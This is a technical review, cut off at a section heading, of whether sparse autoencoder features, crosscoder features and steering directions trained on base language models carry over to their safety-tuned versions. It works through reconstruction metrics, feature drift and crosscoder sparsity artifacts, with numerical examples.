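# Do sparse autoencoder features and steering directions transfer between base and safety-tuned language models?

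## Base models, safety-tuned models and the tools for comparing them

A large language model is trained in two stages before the public uses it. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a safety-tuned model, an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Researchers who study the internals of these models rely heavily on two tools: dictionaries of features, which break a model's internal state into recognisable parts, and steering directions, which change its behaviour when added to that state. They often build these tools on a base model and then try them on the safety-tuned version. If the tools still work there, it is unclear what the safety training changed.

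Perhaps safety training changed only when the model uses its concepts and left the concepts themselves unchanged. A model that behaves well could then still have an intact concept of cruelty. It needs some representation of cruelty to summarise a war novel, and having that representation does not mean it is disposed to act cruelly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) draws a related distinction between what a model represents and how it turns that representation into an answer.

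Transfer also matters because training dictionaries takes a lot of computing power. Training the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) for Google's Gemma 2 models, mostly base models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven Qwen models, six of them base models. The public talks to the tuned versions, so anyone who uses these base-model dictionaries to examine an assistant is relying on transfer. For the tuned Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them further on chat responses.

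### From base model to assistant

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the vector at the last position. Sparse autoencoders and steering both usually operate on the residual stream, which Lieberum and colleagues describe as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones.

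Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training follows. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), first trains a separate reward model on human preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

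The models in *Olmo 3* (2025) are a convenient example because their developers published the intermediate stages along with the final versions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. In a separate branch, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

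These stages don't necessarily train only for safety. Developers mix examples of refusal with instruction-following, coding and mathematics, so comparing a base model with its safety-tuned version measures the effect of all the post-training. Intermediate versions can partly separate the effects of different stages. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models both with the final version and with one that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

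### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the whole vector as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a dictionary much larger than the vector itself. For an activation x it computes

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E gives each feature in the dictionary a score, and the rule σ sets nearly all the scores to zero. The terms b and c are constant offsets. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these columns, each weighted by its feature's score in f, plus the offset.

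Two versions of σ are common. TopK keeps the k largest scores; for Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team kept 50 or 100 out of some 65,000. JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold learned separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². With JumpReLU, it also minimises a penalty proportional to the number of active features, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower its error by activating many features. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. People, or another language model, label the features afterwards from the texts that activate each one most.

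In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, labelled cookery, chemistry and poison, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), with offsets set to zero, and keeps only the top score. If a sentence about arsenic produces the activation (2, 4), the scores are 2 for cookery, 4 for chemistry and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for poison. The encoder keeps only poison, so the rebuilt activation is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64, about 3% of the activation's squared length of 20.

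In this example, one direction both detects the feature and reconstructs the activation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) explains that a trained autoencoder uses separate directions for each feature, a detection direction in the encoder and a representation direction in the decoder. Post-training could in principle damage one without damaging the other.

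### Steering directions

A steering direction needs no dictionary. Researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in some property, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtract one average from the other. For truthfulness, Du and colleagues did this with true and false statements:

d = (mean activation on true statements) − (mean activation on false statements)

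If true statements average (3, 2) and false ones average (1, 2), the difference d is (2, 0). Researchers call this a difference-in-means direction. It captures whatever differs on average between the two sets, including length or tone if those differ, so it depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

Such a direction serves for reading and for pushing. To read, researchers measure the projection of an activation h onto d, which is the dot product of the two divided by the length of d. An activation of (2.8, 0.5) has a projection of 2.8, close to the true average of 3 and far from the false average of 1, so a classifier built on this direction would label the statement true. To push, or steer, they add a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

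h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength and the sign. With α = 1, a typical false-statement activation of (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), and the later layers compute from the new activation. If those layers use the direction, the model's answer should move from "false" towards "true". Researchers can also subtract an activation's entire component along d to test whether a behaviour depends on that component. A feature's direction from a dictionary can replace d. In one method the Qwen Team describe, researchers find the features whose average activation differs most between two sets of examples, then steer with those.

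A direction that separates two groups of texts well may still steer the model poorly. Laubrock explains that the direction can lie at any angle to the boundary where the model's answer switches, and this angle determines how far a given push changes the answer. A push has its full effect when the direction is perpendicular to the boundary. When the direction is parallel to the boundary, a push of any size has no effect, even if the direction separates the texts cleanly.

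### Three meanings of transfer

Du and colleagues use "forward transfer" to mean applying something learned on the base model to the post-trained model, and "backward transfer" to mean the reverse. In either direction, "transfer" can refer to three different claims that are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that a dictionary trained on one model rebuilds the other model's activations with little extra error. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) and other papers report that base dictionaries usually do this for tuned models. The tuned model's activations therefore still lie close to sums of a few of the old directions, but low error doesn't establish which ones. Suppose that in the safety-tuned model the arsenic sentence produces the activation (4, 1) instead of (2, 4). The scores are now 4, 1 and 3.2. Cookery scores highest, so the rebuilt activation is (4, 0).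 The squared error is 1, only about 6% of the activation's squared length of 17, even though the active feature has changed from poison to cookery.

A stronger claim is that a feature responds to the same content in both models. A poison feature, for example, would have to be active on sentences about arsenic and inactive on recipes, both before and after safety tuning. To test this, researchers run the same texts through both models and compare the features one at a time. Agreement shows that the concept is still present in the activations, but it doesn't show how the model uses it.

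The strongest claim is that steering along a direction has the same effect in both models. This requires the later layers to respond to the direction after post-training as they did before. A safety-tuned model might keep its poison feature, but its later layers might now produce a refusal in response to that feature instead of an answer. The sparse autoencoder would still reconstruct the activations and the feature would still respond to the same sentences, but steering would produce something quite different.

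However, successful steering does not guarantee the weaker kinds of transfer. A direction may make a tuned model misbehave even if the model never produces that direction by itself on ordinary prompts. Such a result shows that the later layers still respond to the direction, but not whether the model tends to misbehave without steering, which is usually the more pressing question for safety. The evidence on each kind of transfer comes from a different type of study: reconstruction tests, comparisons of individual features, or steering experiments.

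### Why transfer is plausible, and why it could fail

There would be little reason to expect features or steering directions to transfer between two models trained separately from scratch. In principle, one could rotate a model's residual stream, rotate the weights to match, and get the same outputs from very different activations. The architecture therefore doesn't require two models to represent "poison" in the same direction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) discuss evidence that trained models favour certain coordinates, which they tentatively attribute to the optimizer. That preference still doesn't determine which direction represents a particular concept.

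A safety-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and post-training usually changes them only a little. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the size of the weight change relative to the size of the starting weights in 12 chains of open models. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, and the preference and reinforcement-learning stages that followed changed them by 0.03% to 0.7%. Among the supervised fine-tuning runs, the three aimed at general instruction-following changed the weights by 1.9% to 7.3%, while all five aimed at reasoning changed them by 8.4% or more. Ordinary chat assistants are therefore the favourable case for transfer, and results for them may not hold for reasoning models.

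Papers disagree about how many weights reinforcement learning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5% to 96% of parameters stayed the same, whereas *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that roughly 98% changed in every tuned version of Qwen3-14B it covers, including one tuned by reinforcement learning. This disagreement matters less for transfer than it seems to, because a tiny adjustment to every weight can leave the activations nearly unchanged.

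Outputs also give some evidence that tuned models stay close to their base models, at least after reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that the tuned model's preferred next token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, even at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most.

Some methods also deliberately limit how much the model changes. *Value Drifts* (2025) explains that PPO penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities. This penalty applies to outputs and constrains activations only indirectly, so it gives only limited reason to expect transfer. Developers sometimes leave it out, as Olmo 3's did in their reinforcement-learning stage.

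Transfer could fail, for example, after heavy supervised fine-tuning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes over-trained models in which a small subset of parameters moved very far from the base model. In these models, later reinforcement learning made much smaller changes that were unlikely to undo the damage.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Qi and colleagues split each weight change into parts and found that the gains from post-training came mostly from re-mixing the existing routes from input patterns to output directions, and from reaching directions that a layer had previously ignored. The gains rarely depended on strengthening or weakening the existing routes. The tests mainly covered mathematics, and safety training may work differently. If it works the same way, a base model's directions could survive post-training but have different effects,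 in which case a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would still work but steering would fail.

The text also differs. A safety-tuned model receives each conversation inside a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Many base models saw little of this format in pre-training, and studies that Laubrock reviews suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is found at those markers. When researchers apply a dictionary trained on web pages to an assistant's conversations, both the model and the kind of text change, and either could cause a rise in error. To separate the two causes, researchers also need to measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the base model's activations on chat.

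## Whether a base model's dictionary reconstructs the tuned model's activations

Reconstruction is the easiest kind of transfer to measure. In 2024, four researchers measured it on the open models Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained separate dictionaries on the base and tuned versions of each model, both at a middle layer, then tested how much worse each dictionary reconstructed the other version's activations. Lieberum et al. and Galichin et al. later ran similar tests on newer models.

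### The splicing test

To test a dictionary, researchers run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, replace each activation x with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers on x̂. If the reconstruction is missing something those layers depend on, the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

Researchers usually measure how much worse the model gets by the rise in its loss. At each position the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 1.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the right token.

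A second measure ignores the model's predictions and compares the vectors directly:

unexplained variance = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than replacing every activation with the average. A dictionary that does worse than that scores above 1. Explained variance is one minus this score. Percentages from different papers are not always comparable. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of x instead, which gives the same reconstruction a better score unless the average activation is zero.

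The 2024 team obtained these results for the tuned models on documents from the Pile, a large public collection of pre-training text:

| Tuned model | Loss, untouched | Loss with its own dictionary | Loss with the base dictionary | Variance explained by its own dictionary | Variance explained by the base dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
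| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the tuned model's loss was almost as low with the base dictionary (1.80) as with its own (1.78). The base dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing the activation vectors. It left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the tuned model's own dictionary, so its error was about a quarter larger. It also needed more features, with an average of 126 active per token, compared with 101 for the tuned model's own dictionary and 95 when the base dictionary was used on the base model.

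Researchers often convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered, which compares the spliced model with one whose activations at that layer they have set to zero. In the notation of *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, the formula amounts to

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

The tuned Mistral model has a loss of 10.37 when its activations are zeroed. The base dictionary therefore recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67, or about 98.8%, of the loss added by zeroing. The tuned model's own dictionary recovers about 99%.

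These scores are high mainly because the zeroed model is so bad. Its loss of 10.37 is about what picking tokens at random would give, since e^10.37 is about 32,000, the size of Mistral's vocabulary. Almost any dictionary that keeps the model coherent will therefore score above 90%. For example, a dictionary that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.20 would cut the typical probability of the right token by about 40%, but would still recover 94% of the loss. The 2024 paper acknowledged that the zeroed baseline is unrealistic and suggested expressing the damage as an equivalent loss of training compute instead.

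Even the raw loss can be misleading. On Qwen, the base dictionary damaged the tuned model's predictions less than the tuned model's own dictionary did (3.23 against 3.42), yet it explained 17 points less of the variance. The base dictionary is unlikely to have described the tuned model better than a dictionary trained on that model.

Backward transfer was worse than forward transfer on Mistral. Splicing the tuned model's dictionary into the base model raised the loss from 1.51 to 1.79, while the base model's own dictionary raised it to 1.63. The tuned model's dictionary explained only 52.6% of the variance. This seems to conflict with the idea that tuning simply adds features, because the tuned model's dictionary should then cover the base model quite well. However, that dictionary also activated fewer features on the base model (72 per token against 95), which would raise its error anyway.

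### Outlier tokens, Gemma v1 and a cheap repair

The figures above leave out a small group of tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which dictionaries trained on the other version of the model reconstructed very poorly. In the tuned Mistral model, these vectors made up about 0.2% of activations, nearly all of them at line breaks or at the marker that opens a text. Including them lowered the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% on the tuned Mistral model and from 59.2% to −160% on the tuned Qwen model. It also raised the loss from 1.80 to 1.84 on Mistral and from 3.23 to 3.69 on Qwen.

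*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines such outliers in detail. These "massive activations" are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. They can be mostly independent of the text, and they draw the model's attention mechanism towards the tokens that carry them. A dictionary that reconstructs them poorly may not have missed any concept, but it will still damage the model when researchers splice it in.

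Gemma v1 2B failed more seriously, because the base dictionary broke the tuned model even without the outliers. The team attributed this to an unusually large difference between the base and tuned weights. A follow-up project found a similar contrast in models tuned for narrower tasks. In a Mistral model tuned on mathematics, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and the base dictionary explained 58% of the variance, down from 68% on the base model. In a Gemma v1 model tuned first as an assistant and then on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the reconstruction collapsed. Comparing activations on the same text is quick, so it might serve as an early warning, but two models are too few to show at what similarity reconstruction starts to fail.

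A little further training largely solved the outlier problem. The 2024 team trained Mistral's base dictionary on the tuned model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train the tuned model's own dictionary from scratch. With outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the dictionary trained from scratch. The further-trained dictionary was also sparser, with 86 active features per token compared with 101. On Qwen, 2.5 million tokens of further training raised explained variance from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the tuned model's own dictionary.

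The team did not try the repair on Gemma v1, so it may not fix a dictionary that fails outright. They also did not check whether the repaired features still had clear meanings. The repair is useful for anyone who needs a working dictionary for an assistant, but it is weaker evidence about what tuning changed, because the extra training can also move the dictionary's directions, and then it is no longer really the base model's dictionary.

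### Why the two measures disagree

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. They trained the tuned model's dictionaries on pre-training documents wrapped in Gemma's chat markers. They used both sets of dictionaries to rebuild the tuned model's activations on 1,024 responses it had generated. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the tuned model's own, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. Rescaling the tuned model's activations to the base model's average size did not help, so a simple change of scale is probably not the cause.

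Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary would have no entries for these new features, so its unexplained variance would rise, but the loss would barely change.

The Mistral results fit this hypothesis too, but they could also mean that loss is an insensitive measure. In *Llama Scope*, splicing a base dictionary into layer 15 raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the tuned model's by only 0.090. *Llama Scope* cautions that this doesn't mean the dictionary fits the tuned model better, and suggests that the chat task is more tolerant of errors. Loss is an even poorer measure on the user's half of a conversation, where Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in a base dictionary sometimes lowered it. Their explanation is that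 post-training doesn't train the model to predict what users write, so the model has no reason to be good at it.

Safety training could also add an important feature that the base dictionary lacks entirely, with little effect on the average loss in the splicing test. Whether an assistant refuses a request can depend on the first few tokens of its answer. If the missing feature matters at only one token in 500, and the loss at that token rises from 0.1 to 5 without it, the average loss rises by about 0.01, half the difference between the two Mistral dictionaries.

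### Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of chat text

Galichin and colleagues measured how much of a base dictionary's extra error comes from tuning and how much from chat text. They trained base dictionaries on the SlimPajama pre-training text collection for six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on pre-training text and on real chatbot conversations, and for the tuned model on conversations.

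Changing the text added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance, and changing the model added another 2 to 3. So roughly two-thirds of the increase would have happened without any safety tuning.

Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries directly on the tuned models' conversations. The base dictionaries did about 9 points worse than these, but the gap is hard to interpret. The tuned models' dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens (0.5 billion against 2 billion), so with equal training the gap would probably be wider. But much of their advantage may come from being trained on chat text. Training a dictionary on the base model's activations from conversations would help to show how much.

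How much tuning lowers explained variance may also depend on the text. The 2024 team kept the text fixed and changed only the model, and explained variance fell by 7 points for Mistral (from 68.1% to 60.9%) and by 15 for Qwen 1.5 0.5B (from 74.4% to 59.2%). The comparison with the later study is loose because the models and dictionaries differ, but the drop is clearly not always 2 to 3 points. One possible reason for the larger drops is that tuned models are worse at predicting raw documents. The tuned Qwen model's loss on the Pile was 2.99, compared with 2.29 for its base model.

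Of the six models, only the two Qwen2.5 models had base dictionaries that hardly deteriorated under any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pre-training, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the Qwen2.5 base models were already partly assistants before post-training. A small difference between the base and tuned versions would then be weak evidence of how much post-training changes a model that has never seen a conversation. A direct test would need pairs of base models that differ only in whether their pre-training included conversations.

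The explanation could also be purely numerical. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen2.5-7B, massive activations put 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Even a serious failure outside that direction would barely change this total. If the 33% rose to 50%, the unexplained share of total variance would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

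Leaving out the first token of each text, a common precaution, works for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan did not study transfer, so it is unknown whether the dominant direction accounts for the Qwen2.5 result. Researchers could find out by measuring the fraction of variance left unexplained outside that direction in both the base and tuned versions. The problem barely affects the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, for which this fraction is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the fraction unexplained overall.

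### Failure at the deepest layer

Most of these experiments did not test the layers closest to the model's output. The 2024 team used middle layers, and the deepest layers that Lieberum, Galichin and their colleagues tested were about three-quarters of the way through the model. *Llama Scope* tested base dictionaries at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a sample of real chats. The loss and the number of active features held up at every layer except the last.

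In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained dictionaries with identical settings at six layers of the base and instruction-tuned versions, then spliced both kinds into the tuned version. From layer 1 to layer 23, the two had nearly identical effects on the loss. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the tuned model's own, especially when the model was answering instructions.

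Wang and colleagues suggest that directions from the base model's deepest layers fail to capture what the tuned model needs to follow instructions. That would make sense if activations near the output mostly determine which words come next, since post-training directly trains the model's word choice. On this reading, tuning leaves the model's concepts largely alone and changes how it turns them into an answer. The reconstruction results are compatible with this reading but can't confirm it, because they don't identify which directions the base dictionary lacks.

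### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Researchers already reuse base dictionaries on tuned models. Galichin and colleagues used one from Gemma 2 2B to study how the tuned version refuses harmful requests. The splicing results partly support this practice, since a tuned model's later layers can usually process the activations a base dictionary reconstructs. But splicing replaces the whole activation at once, so it tests the sum of the active features rather than each one's contribution. A dictionary can get the sum roughly right with the wrong features, as in the earlier example where cookery replaced poison.

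The features in a base dictionary may not correspond to real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Many dangerous concepts are probably rare in the text used to train dictionaries, so a base dictionary may lack them even before anyone tunes the model.

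Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. That 6-point gap is slightly smaller than the 7 to 8 points that base dictionaries lost in the six-model experiment. Because dictionaries with very different directions can differ this little in explained variance, researchers can't infer from a small loss that the features survived. It would be useful to train one of these nearly random dictionaries on a base model and splice it into the tuned version. If it transferred as well as a normal dictionary, successful reconstruction would be very weak evidence of shared concepts.

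Different dictionaries can also fit the same model about equally well. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on each of ten models, changing only the random starting point, and counted a feature as shared if another run learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 44% to 68% of features were shared, depending on the model. Of the 50 features in GPT-2 whose removal most hurt the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no match in another run.

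## Which features change, and whether tuning adds new ones

Post-training could keep the base model's features but change when they are active. For example, a poison feature that responded to any mention of arsenic might, after safety tuning, respond most strongly when people ask how to use it. Post-training could also create features that the base model lacks, such as one that is active only when a user asks the assistant for something harmful.

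Galichin and colleagues argue that tuning re-uses existing features, a process they call feature drift. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used a tool called a crosscoder and reported that tuning also adds new features.

### Testing for re-use

Galichin and colleagues ran the same pre-training text through the base and tuned versions of six models and compared the two activations at each token. At most tokens the activations were so similar that a dictionary fitting one should also fit the other, so the team kept only tokens where their cosine similarity was below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across the models was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers.

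On these tokens, they asked whether the base dictionary gets closer to the tuned model's activation x_t than the base model's own activation x_b does:

explained ratio = (average of ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²) / (average of ‖x_t − x_b‖²)

Here x̂_t is the base dictionary's reconstruction of x_t. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary captured much of what had changed, but a ratio in this range is easy to reach. When two vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of either one's squared length. Any dictionary with a squared error of 10% of x_t's squared length would therefore have a ratio below 0.53, whatever tuning had changed.

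The second measure compares the features that the dictionary activates for the two models:

intersection ratio = (number of features active in both) / (number active in at least one)

The dictionaries in this experiment keep exactly 100 features per token. If the two models share 50 of these features, 150 different features are active in at least one model, and the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so only about 18 to 67 of the 100 features were the same. Since the base dictionary still reconstructs the tuned model's activations fairly well, Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which old features are active without requiring new ones.

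This low overlap does not establish a large change, because the test has no baseline. It used the tokens where the activations differed most, and the ratio gives a barely active feature the same weight as a dominant one. Because the number of features is fixed at 100, a small disturbance can replace one weak feature with another.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) gives some idea of how sensitive features are to changes that involve no training. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer bits, as developers do to save memory, and applied the same dictionary to both versions of the model. A feature survived if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. At 6 bits, only 51.3% of features survived, although the rounding raised the model's loss by only about 0.04 (and lowered it when measured another way). None of the other features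 fell below a correlation of 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. Features that never became very active were the most fragile.

Duan's measure differs from the intersection ratio, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the drift in tuned models could be the same kind of blurring. Running Galichin and colleagues' test on a base model and a rounded copy of it would show how much of the drift could be blurring.

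Reinforcement learning seems to cause less turnover. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked one fixed dictionary through training. The overlap between the active features and those of the base model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, which means roughly 27 of the 32 features active at a time stayed the same. The study did not focus on the tokens that had changed most, which probably explains part of the difference from Galichin and colleagues' figures. Features also changed more in deeper layers. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27.

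Over the same training run, unexplained variance rose only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.539, so a reconstruction score alone would not have revealed most of the turnover. But this dictionary left about half of the variance unexplained from the start, and any new features could be in that half.

Drift can also be too large for the old dictionary to reconstruct the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pushed unexplained variance above 1. Feature overlap suggested that about 80% of the concepts were gone. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changed the basis of the representation space rather than only adjusting feature activations. That may be right, but a dictionary that fails this badly can't show which concepts are missing. It would fail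 in the same way if fine-tuning had rotated every direction and left all the concepts intact.

### One dictionary for two models

A base dictionary can't contain a feature that only the tuned model has, so a search for new features needs a dictionary that has seen both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both at once. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes it as a single autoencoder that encodes and decodes the two models' activations simultaneously. For a pair of activations x_b and x_t on the same token, it computes

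f = ReLU(E_b x_b + E_t x_t + a)

x̂_b = D_b f + c_b

x̂_t = D_t f + c_t

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and a, c_b and c_t are constant offsets. Both models share one list of feature scores, f, but each feature j has one direction, u_j, for rebuilding the base model's activation and another, v_j, for rebuilding the tuned model's.

If only the tuned model uses a feature, the crosscoder has no use for u_j, and its length should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by relative length:

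relative length = ½ × (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖))

The score is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length, and 0.975 when u_j has length 0.1 and v_j has length 2. After training, researchers by convention label a feature "tuned-only" if its score is 0.9 or more, "base-only" if it is 0.1 or less, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't force any feature to belong to only one model.

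Early results suggested that tuning adds features for new concepts. When Anthropic's researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024, they found features with almost no direction in the base model. Galichin and colleagues mention tool use and apologies among later examples. The four researchers who ran the 2024 reconstruction tests also trained a crosscoder on the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its 16,384 features, 14,652 were shared, 265 were tuned-only and 98 were base-only.

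### How the sparsity penalty creates false new features

Many of these tuned-only features turned out to exist in the base model too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep the number of active features low. For each active feature, training added a cost proportional to

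f_j × (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

This penalty can produce a false tuned-only feature in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose both models have a concept, but it's weaker in the base model. If keeping u_j long enough to reconstruct the weak version adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, training shrinks u_j to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it is now part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

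The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and a score of 3. As a single shared feature, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead learn a tuned-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a score of 3. Their combined penalty is 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6, and the reconstruction is identical, so the training objective does not favour the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

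Minder and colleagues detect false cases with a check called latent scaling. For each model, they find the multiple β of a supposedly tuned-only feature that best fits that model's activations. Roughly, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the feature is active. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in both models, but when the feature is active, the concept is present every time in the tuned model and only 70% of the time in the base model. Then β is 2 for the tuned model and 1.4 for the base model. The ratio of base to tuned is 0.7, so the feature isn't exclusive to the tuned model. A real tuned-only feature should have a ratio near 0. Applying the check to the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction detects decoupling.

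Their corrected crosscoder also replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps an average of k features active per input. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k feature activations with the highest values of f_j × (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖) and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalize long directions, so it removes the pressure to shrink u_j. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the n × k places instead of one, which discourages splitting.

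Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on several pairs of models. For Gemma 2 2B they used the middle layer and 73,728 features. A false feature in this table is one with a ratio above 0.6:

| Tuned model | Tuned-only features with the old penalty | False | Tuned-only features with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
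| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further tuned on medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, which compare an already tuned model with a further tuned version, the corrected crosscoder found no tuned-only features. Turning a base model into an assistant seems to add features that narrower training does not.

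The figure of 134 for Gemma depends on where the cut-off falls. Of the 3,176 features with the highest relative length in Minder and colleagues' corrected crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 on both checks, and 979 had ratios below 0.4. With the old penalty, the numbers were 13 and 201. So the corrected rule removed most of the false features and also found more features that are specific to the tuned model. Even the higher count, 979, is only 1.3% of the dictionary.

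### What the surviving features respond to

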